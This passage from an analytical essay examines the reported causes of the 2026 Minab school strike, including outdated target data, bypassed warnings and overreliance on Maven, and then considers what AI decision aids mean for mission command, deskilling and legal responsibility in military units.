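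A general from outside Central Command took charge of the investigation, and Central Command had the findings by April. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, another summary of CNN's reporting, quotes an official who blamed the further delay on mistakes going back years. The Defense Intelligence Agency would normally fully review the intelligence after such a notable strike, but as of early July nobody had ordered a review. One source told CNN that the review could not take place during the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon feared a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president.

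More than two dozen senators asked in July for an unclassified version of the findings. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) says Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Secretary Hegseth had told staff not to release the report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest. No news of a release had appeared by early December.

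The leaked accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date and that a correction failed to reach the target database. They may share some sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. They differ more on why nobody caught the error.

### Would better software have noticed the school?

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who build target lists. They thought AI would probably have avoided the mistake. A scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, and an internet search would have too. Software can run such searches for every target on a list, which no staff has time to do.

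A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a force plans to strike 1,000 fixed targets on the first day, and an analyst needs four hours to recheck each one. Rechecking them all would take 4,000 hours, or 167 analysts working 12-hour shifts for two days. Now suppose a program first compares every target with recent images, maps and business listings. Five of the targets are actually civilian, and the program flags four of them, along with 5 percent of the military targets by mistake. The analysts then have about 54 targets to recheck, which is 216 hours of work, or nine people over the same two days. They can remove the four flagged civilian sites, but the fifth stays on the list.

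These numbers are invented, and there is no published test of such a program on a real target list. Pentagon data published in 2024, and repeated by Air Force Times, showed that Maven's accuracy at identifying objects fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those results give only slight reason for caution here, because finding a school in a business directory is a different and probably easier task.

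The larger difficulty is that software for comparing satellite images already existed. Albergotti writes that a person usually had to notice something odd before asking for a comparison, and a reviewer who trusted the database had no reason to ask. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery in use was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the playground was already there, and planners might have found the school without a new picture if a person or program had examined the site without assuming that the label was right.

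The claim that AI would have caught the error is plausible for a system that automatically checks every target, but it is much weaker as a defense of the AI the military actually had.

### Warnings that people set aside

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026), a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that a badly designed process for choosing targets caused the Minab strike, whatever tools the staff used. Crootof compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one that hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. Researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. The Pentagon responded in 2022 with a plan to reduce such mistakes and hired about 166 people to carry it out.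 Under Hegseth, it abandoned the policies and eliminated the positions.

CNN's July account of the bypassed warnings fits well with the argument Crootof made in April. If the account is right, the system had already produced the warning that mattered and people with authority chose to go ahead, so a more accurate program would have given them another warning to bypass.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, also puts much of the blame on the institution. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. As a founder of the military's AI program, Shanahan might prefer to blame something other than AI, but he also told Albergotti that people could come to rely too much on machine outputs.

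The cuts explain less than Crootof suggests. The wrong entry survived from about 2016 until the strike, and for part of that time the Pentagon still had the civilian-protection staff whose loss Crootof regrets, who evidently didn't correct it. Their absence in 2026 removed one more chance to catch an old error. "Institutional failure" is also so broad that it fits almost any mistaken strike. An army that accepted the diagnosis would still have to decide whether to hire analysts, improve its databases or adopt a rule against bypassing warnings.

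### What staff expected of Maven

Bloomberg's September account of the unreleased inquiry gives AI a larger role. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026), a Russian-language summary, lists faulty intelligence, old satellite images and excessive trust in Maven among the causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence on its own, but it did not flag the problem at Minab.

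The staff apparently assumed the data was sound because the machine raised no alert, which is an error of omission rather than the acceptance of bad advice. If so, the danger came from assuming that the machine ran a check it may never have been designed to run.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software caused the strike. According to Erfan, Palantir gave Maven new functions after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people missed. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't prove that Palantir had promised one earlier or that the staff had good reason to assume one existed.

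Bloomberg and CNN seem to disagree about whether software gave a warning. Bloomberg's sources describe a missing alert, while CNN's describe alerts that officials bypassed. Both could be right if the alerts came from a program other than Maven, or if they warned only that the file was old and not that the site had changed. If staff never saw a warning, the remedy is better software or a better understanding of it, but if commanders saw one and carried on, the remedy is a rule that stops the strike until someone has checked.

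The same inquiry reportedly found that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90 percent, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No one from that team reviewed the Minab site. Even ten people could not have examined every target closely when the force struck more than 1,000 in 24 hours. They could have started with sites next to civilian buildings, but it is unknown whether they would have reached the Minab site in time.

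On September 16, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI increasingly identifies and recommends targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Minab supports the claim about approval, since approval is worth little if the people approving rely on the same wrong entry. The claim about time needs a qualification. The school had been in the same place for years, whereas a mobile launcher may leave within the hour. Commanders created the hurry by choosing to strike so many targets on the first day, a pace that Maven made possible.

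Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" overstates the reported findings, in which AI is one of several causes. Those findings are still the best evidence that reliance on AI contributed to the strike, because the sources were directly familiar with the inquiry. Only the report itself could show how much weight the investigators gave to that reliance.

### Connecting the databases

The most direct remedy would be to connect the tool that held the analyst's note to the target database. The Los Angeles Times found that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected this way. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Some targeting experts therefore want more integration and AI, including automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps.

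This explanation accounts best for how long the wrong entry lasted. A US military analyst had written down the correct information, but the officers choosing targets had no easy way to find it. Advocates of integration can also point out that the failure happened in a part of the system that was still old and manual.

But Maven already combined many data sources, and a force can do that and still miss the one that matters. Combining sources also doesn't settle which record should prevail when they conflict. The database listed the building as military, and a single analyst's note indicated otherwise. A program that favored the official entry could have hidden the note, while one that displayed every conflict might have produced more warnings than anyone had time to read. The safest design would suspend a target whenever a credible record suggested civilian use, and require a named person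 to lift the suspension.

Some barriers between systems are also deliberate. Sources told CNN that Central Command had "locked down" what it learned from interviewing the people involved in the strike, letting only a few officers see it, while other commanders were still attacking targets in Iran. Those commanders might have had similar errors in their own target lists. Better links between databases would not help if headquarters withheld the information.

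The disconnected records best explain why the entry was wrong. If CNN's sources are right, the bypassed warnings best explain why the strike went ahead anyway. Misplaced trust in Maven may have made people less likely to check. These explanations are compatible, and correcting any one of the failures might have saved the school.

### What remains unknown about AI's part

It isn't clear whether AI proposed the site. Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a list people had compiled over decades. These accounts would be consistent if software had drawn up the first day's list from the older one, but no public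 document confirms this.

The public doesn't know whether Maven ranked the site or recommended the weapon, whether it displayed the age of the data, or how long anyone looked at the result. The command reportedly used Claude in the opening strikes, but no published evidence connects Claude to this target.

Publishing the report may not answer all of these questions. When asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly involved AI, the department said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. An investigator would need a record of what the software showed, to whom and when. Without one, the investigator would have to rely on the memories of people who had dealt with many targets in a few days.

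Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether an AI mistook a school for a base is too narrow, because AI can worsen the consequences of faulty intelligence it didn't create. This is a sound point about speed. In a day, a staff that can prepare only 100 targets will act on fewer wrong entries than one that can prepare 1,000 from the same database. But the argument is about faster targeting in general and may not explain the Minab strike, since the school could easily have been among the first 100 targets.

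### What the three positions can claim

A distant headquarters was confidently wrong about Minab, and defenders of mission command might cite the strike as proof that this can happen. But there was no commander on the spot who could have decided instead. A ship's captain who was free to act would have had the same coordinates and no better view of the school. The most useful knowledge belonged to an analyst who had no power over the target list. Defenders could reasonably extend their principle to that analyst by letting junior intelligence staff suspend a target until a commander reviews it. They can also point out that, according to CNN, senior people bypassed the warnings.

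Advocates of central analysis have a stronger claim, because the failure was that nobody combined two records about the same building, which were held in separate systems. But the target database was itself a shared, authoritative source, and its error misled everyone who relied on it. The Minab strike therefore supports building a better central system but gives little reason to trust the one a force already has.

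Officers who want central analysis with local decisions can claim that the case supports separating analysis from decisions, because moving the authority to strike up or down the hierarchy would not have changed the database entry. But their safeguard is a local commander who can question the advice and refuse it. In a preplanned missile strike, nobody has that role unless headquarters assigns it. The civilian-protection team at Central Command came closest to having that role, but the team had one member by the first day of the war.

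## What happens to judgment in front-line units?

Keeping decisions local depends on a captain who can examine a recommendation and refuse it. Even if an army gives captains that role, they can lose the authority, time or skill to perform it. When the company is looking for a way across the river, the brigade may now pick the crossing. If the choice is still the captain's, the captain may be too busy reading messages to notice the ford, or may have relied on the software for so long that planning a crossing without it is too hard.

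Each loss needs its own remedy. New approval rules can restore the captain's authority, but they can't provide more time or skill. The losses also make each other worse. If the brigade always makes the captain's decisions, the captain gets out of practice, which gives the brigade a good reason to keep making them.

### Authority can move to a model

Captains could lose authority to a shared AI model, not only to superiors who watch and intervene, the more familiar threat. Theo Lipsky argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that if commanders at every level consult the same model, decisions become centralized in it, even if no general gives an order.

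Lipsky starts from Leo Tolstoy, who served as an artillery officer in besieged Sevastopol and later portrayed generals as only imagining that they controlled battles. Tolstoy thought outcomes depended on countless small causes that no general could see. Lipsky raises three objections to the idea that software could solve this problem by combining thousands of reports. Every unit would get its advice from the same source, however good. Models extend old patterns and give overconfident answers when the facts don't fit. And soldiers may trust the model over what they see themselves.

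The first objection would hold even for an excellent model. Twenty captains working separately may find a trick that one adviser would never suggest, and Army doctrine relies on that ingenuity. The second objection has weakened since 2025, because the best models can now solve hard problems unlike those they trained on. But they can still be confidently wrong about a battlefield they can barely observe.

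On the third, Paul Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 senior American officers and nearly 500 officer cadets in late 2023, also for the Modern War Institute. The cadets trusted military AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. But the survey measured the trust people reported, and the West Point cadets who later took the airplane test resisted wrong advice better than civilians did.

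The US Army lists the effect of AI on initiative as an open research question for officers. In papers from 2025, Captain Stephanie Albanese expects mission command to fade once every echelon has the same information, while Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald expects a shared view of the situation to help subordinates operate independently.

### One tablet and a staff of 150

A brigade commander and a company commander can now look at nearly the same map. In another essay for the Modern War Institute, Major C. Wayne Culbreth, who develops AI tools for small-unit commanders, points out that the brigade commander has a staff of 150 to help interpret it. The company commander may be in a basement under artillery fire with a single tablet and only a radio operator to help, because the executive officer is probably handling supplies and the first sergeant moving the wounded.

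That tablet can carry video from the company's drones, satellite and electronic warfare reports, tools for artillery and airspace, chat rooms with neighboring units, and new instructions from two headquarters. Culbreth objects that the Army judges its networks by how fast they move data, not by how many decisions they require a captain to make each hour. A system might cut the time from detection to firing from ten minutes to thirty seconds, but force the captain to follow six chats and three video feeds to avoid hitting friendly troops.

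Culbreth would make the captain's mental workload a "key performance parameter", the Pentagon's term for a requirement that can put a program in doubt if it isn't met. Testers would count the systems, channels and decisions a captain has to manage while fighting. Culbreth also wants AI to sort information by the commander's intent. The AI might hide a neighboring unit's drone video, for example, until enemy armor appears there or the neighbor's attack fails.

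A hypothetical example shows why even an imperfect filter could help. Suppose 120 messages arrive in an hour, four of them matter, and each takes 30 seconds to read, so reading them all would take the whole hour. A captain who can spare 15 minutes and reads at random will see, on average, one of the four. Now suppose a filter passes nine-tenths of the important messages and a tenth of the rest. The captain reads about 15 messages in under eight minutes and misses an important one only once every two and a half hours on average. The drawback is that the captain then sees an empty inbox instead of the 90 unread messages that would show how much had gone unread.

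Culbreth's example from Ukraine is weaker than the argument it supports. The defenders of Pokrovsk could see Russian soldiers infiltrating the city but struggled to respond. They were also short of infantry, a problem that filtering information could not have fixed. Some Ukrainian companies have tried a simpler remedy by putting more people in the command post to watch the screens.

### Do people lose the skills they hand to a machine?

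No army appears to have published a study of whether officers who plan with AI get worse at planning without it. The best field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes a study of four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 procedures.

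The study can't establish that the software caused the decline. The researchers adjusted for some differences between the two groups of patients, but others may remain. They also didn't report how long doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures did not fall significantly, which it treats as evidence against a real loss of skill. That objection is only partly convincing, because one of those measures, the average number of adenomas found per examination, fell by about a fifth, much like the main result, and narrowly missed statistical significance. The other, the number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, did not fall at all.

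A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in how often doctors found growths of at least five millimeters during colonoscopies after a period with AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after that period.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
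| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences among patients, neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a small loss but hard to reconcile with one as large as the Polish estimate.

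Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss of skill may be real but temporary. That would help little if a captain's link failed in the middle of a battle. Like the Polish doctors, the captain would have been using the software until recently, perhaps that same morning, and wouldn't get a hundred routine cases in which to recover.

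Flying is closer to command, because it involves planning as well as perception. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, describes a NASA-led study of 16 airline pilots. According to *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, the pilots' ability to scan instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, choosing the next navigation step and recognizing failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse. The study didn't follow the same pilots over time, so it doesn't show how the weaker skills became weak. But those skills are much like the ones a captain in a front-line unit needs when the screen fails.

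Reliance on AI may also affect whether people keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved 12 fraction problems with AI help, then continued without it. They solved fewer of the remaining problems than a control group and skipped more. The first experiment screened out weak participants more effectively in the control group than in the AI group, so the researchers designed a second experiment to remove this flaw. Twelve problems are too few for an old skill to decay, so the result is better evidence of lost persistence than of lost skill.

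People worry about these effects more than the evidence yet justifies. In a survey reported by Scientific American, 77 percent of American physicians feared losing skills to AI. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical research, bases its case for lost skill on the Polish study alone.

Any effect probably won't be the same size in armies. Doctors repeat one task hundreds of times, and laboratory tests show them whether they were right. A captain makes few real combat decisions and may never learn what a different choice would have led to. Most captains also lack experience comparable to 2,000 procedures, so the greater danger for them may be never acquiring the skill, rather than losing it.

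Even if relying on AI greatly weakened a company's own judgment, the company could still make better decisions with the software than without it. In the earlier example of unreliable links, central advice was right 90 percent of the time and a trained company's own judgment 75 percent. Suppose reliance on AI cuts the company's own judgment by a fifth, as in the Polish study, to 60 percent. If the link works for a share *p* of decisions, the company is right 0.6 + 0.3*p* of the time. When *p* is above one half, that is still better than a company that never uses the software, so the loss matters most to units that expect heavy jamming.

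### AI as a coach

Benjamin Jensen, a scholar at the Marine Corps University, and Army Major General Jake Kwon argue in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) that AI can help junior leaders. They imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose captain sends a platoon to hold a piece of ground. Software proposes ways to defend it based on the terrain, doctrine and past battles, and the platoon leader refines the proposals and gives the orders. The lieutenant, who would otherwise have thought of one plan, compares several, and the captain, who has no staff, gets some of the help a staff would provide.

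Jensen and Kwon also want soldiers to practice constantly in simulations and decision games that include AI. This may be the best answer to the fear of lost skill. A lieutenant who makes ten serious decisions in each of four field exercises gets 40 a year. Five short games a week, with one such decision each, would provide about 250. Lieutenants could get far more practice from software that plays the enemy and criticizes their plans afterwards than they lose to software that writes plans for them.

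The medical results suggest that coaching has to be deliberate. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths while the software was marking them, but showed no clear improvement once it was gone. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult diagnoses, doctors without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is old, but a better model won't automatically close the gap between the model alone and the doctors who had it, because that gap concerns how people use advice.

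Lipsky wants officers to learn to plan without AI first, and then prove throughout their careers that they still can. Aviation has a somewhat similar practice. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the US aviation regulator tells pilots to keep up their manual flying and continually check whether the automation's output makes sense. Lipsky also wants exercises with deliberately faulty models. These would train officers to notice when a model's output doesn't match conditions on the ground, which they can't learn by practicing without AI. George Marshall and Joseph Stilwell gave students at the Army's Infantry School bad maps between the world wars for much the same reason.

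### Prediction is not judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2022 that AI would make people more important in war. They distinguish prediction, which fills in missing information from available data, from judgment, which determines how much each possible outcome matters. As AI makes prediction easier, judgment becomes more valuable, because a decision needs both.

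Suppose software predicts that the company has an 80 percent chance of using the ford unseen. It has a 95 percent chance at a neighboring unit's crossing, but would arrive two hours later. Let *D* be the harm if the enemy catches the company in the water, and *L* the harm from the delay. The ford is better if

0.2*D* < 0.05*D* + *L*, or *L* > 0.15*D*

The software can supply the percentages, but someone has to decide whether two hours matter more than a 15 percent chance of disaster. That decision depends on what the brigade is trying to do.

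James Johnson argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that machines which infer patterns from past data can't supply the orientation that Boyd's decision loop requires in a war full of chance and enemy reactions. Orientation draws on culture, experience and a sense of how events are unfolding, and it shapes what a person notices. Johnson therefore expects junior leaders with initiative, empathy and creativity to matter more as AI spreads, and doubts that AI is suited even to routine tasks in fast, complex combat.

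AI has improved a great deal since 2022, and it can now predict some of what used to require judgment. In the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, software produced whole plans, and nearly all of the best tool's plans were workable. A current language model can read in the brigade's order that everyone must be across by nightfall and infer that delay is harmful, in effect predicting the commander's judgment. AI agents can also search for missing facts, such as the weather data that some early Air Force tools lacked.

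Johnson's doubts about routine tasks therefore look too sweeping. His doubts about novelty and deception are harder to dismiss, because the Air Force gave its tools a clear goal and prepared data. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected AI to do well under those conditions, but warned that both are often missing in war. No published test shows how well a current AI planner identifies what matters when its orders are out of date and the enemy is feeding it false reports.

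The argument that AI makes human judgment more valuable still holds as software improves, because it doesn't depend on machines being bad at anything. A model may estimate *D* and *L* very well, but the estimate is right only if it matches what a responsible commander wants. However, the argument doesn't establish which commander that should be. If the brigade staff sets both values once for every company, the captain exercises less judgment even though human judgment has become more valuable.

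### Would software have ordered the charge?

Antonio Salinas and David Gioe worry about one kind of judgment, the willingness to act when the odds are poor. In their essay in the Modern War Institute's collection, they give the example of Joshua Chamberlain, who was holding the end of the Union line on Little Round Top at Gettysburg in 1863. With about 350 men left and almost no ammunition, he ordered a bayonet charge, and it worked. Salinas and Gioe think any modern decision aid would have recommended withdrawal.

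Whether software would have recommended Chamberlain's charge depends on what it is designed to maximize. Suppose holding the hill is worth 100 points, losing the regiment is worth −20, and a safe withdrawal is worth zero. A charge with a 30 percent chance of success is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16 points. A program that ranks plans by their chance of success would reject the charge, but one that ranks them by expected points would choose it. Chamberlain may still have known something that both calculations left out, such as how his men would respond to the order.

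Another of Salinas and Gioe's examples supports central analysis. Eisenhower launched the Normandy invasion during a spell of bad weather because Allied forecasters, who had data from the Atlantic, had found a 36-hour break in the storm. The Germans lacked that data and expected no landing. Salinas and Gioe accept that better information can make commanders bolder. They also concede that people remember the gambles that succeeded, and they name Gallipoli and Market Garden among those that failed.

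Their more persuasive concern is that if an inquiry into a failure can cite the software's low estimate against a commander who took a risk, other commanders will learn to follow the estimate. They would become more cautious and more predictable, even if the software wasn't designed to have that effect.

### Which principles of mission command can a machine meet?

A machine can be a subordinate as well as an adviser. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do. They judge that a machine can meet the principles of competence and risk acceptance, but not mutual trust. For shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, their answer is "yes and no", depending on the task.

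Mutual trust fails because a commander can have confidence in a machine that has performed well, but the machine can't trust the commander. The mixed ratings reflect how much harder it is to follow a commander's intent when the mission is broad and the situation is unclear.

In one invented example, a commander sends a robotic vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to a hospital, with orders to stay hidden and to ask before taking any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around adds 7 percent. The vehicle asks for permission, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour and reports again. The commander approves afterwards. A good lieutenant would have done the same, although the decision would be harder to approve if the enemy had found the vehicle on the detour.

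Hepworth and colleagues took the ratings from a 2020 analysis, which predates modern language models. Software now understands ordinary written orders far better, so the ratings for intent and orders are probably too low for many well-defined tasks. The rating for risk acceptance seems too high. A machine can calculate a risk and act on it, but in Army doctrine the commander who accepts a risk also answers for the result.

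### Who answers for following or refusing advice?

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a staff with days to plan a missile strike must do more than a captain under fire.

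A captain who receives a target from a distant system doesn't have to repeat the whole analysis. Commanders have always relied on other people's reports, and may do so unless they have reason to doubt them. But even when a person at headquarters has approved the target, the captain should make the checks that time allows: what the object is, when anyone last observed it, whether civilians are near, and whether the location on the screen matches what the company can see.

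If the advice is wrong and the captain follows it, the captain's legal responsibility depends on what they knew or should have found out. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the destruction of property in northern Norway. Rendulic had feared a Soviet pursuit that never came, and the tribunal judged his decision by the facts as they appeared at the time. Marta Bo, a legal researcher, explains in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. But a gross failure to verify can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a war crime requires.

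People far from the captain can also be responsible. Bo argues that staff who set up a targeting system with outdated data would breach the duty to take precautions. Commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. That rule covers crimes, not honest mistakes, so there may be nobody criminally liable for a wrong recommendation that everyone checked reasonably.

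A captain is legally much freer to reject correct advice to fire than correct advice to hold fire. If the software correctly identifies a launcher and the captain declines to fire, the captain has generally not broken the law of armed conflict, which limits attacks and seldom requires them. The captain may still have to answer to the army, especially if a superior had turned the recommendation into an order. If the software correctly warns that a building is a school and the captain attacks anyway, the warning becomes evidence that the captain knew of the danger.

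Careers also give officers a reason to follow advice they think is wrong. Suppose a captain thinks a recommendation is 60 percent likely to be wrong, and expects twice as much blame for wrongly refusing it as for wrongly following it. The expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following it and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for refusing it, so the captain follows it to minimize blame, even though it is probably wrong. In general, if wrongly refusing advice brings *b* times as much blame as wrongly following it, the captain refuses only when the chance that the advice is wrong exceeds *b* ÷ (1 + *b*). This threshold is 67 percent when *b* is 2, and 80 percent when *b* is 4.

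An army that wants captains to use their judgment has to bring *b* close to 1 for ordinary tactical decisions. Salinas and Gioe suggest teaching officers how to disagree with a machine, and rewarding informed risks even when they fail. Inquiries would also have to judge a refusal as the tribunal judged Rendulic, by what the captain knew, including what the company could see as well as what the screen showed.
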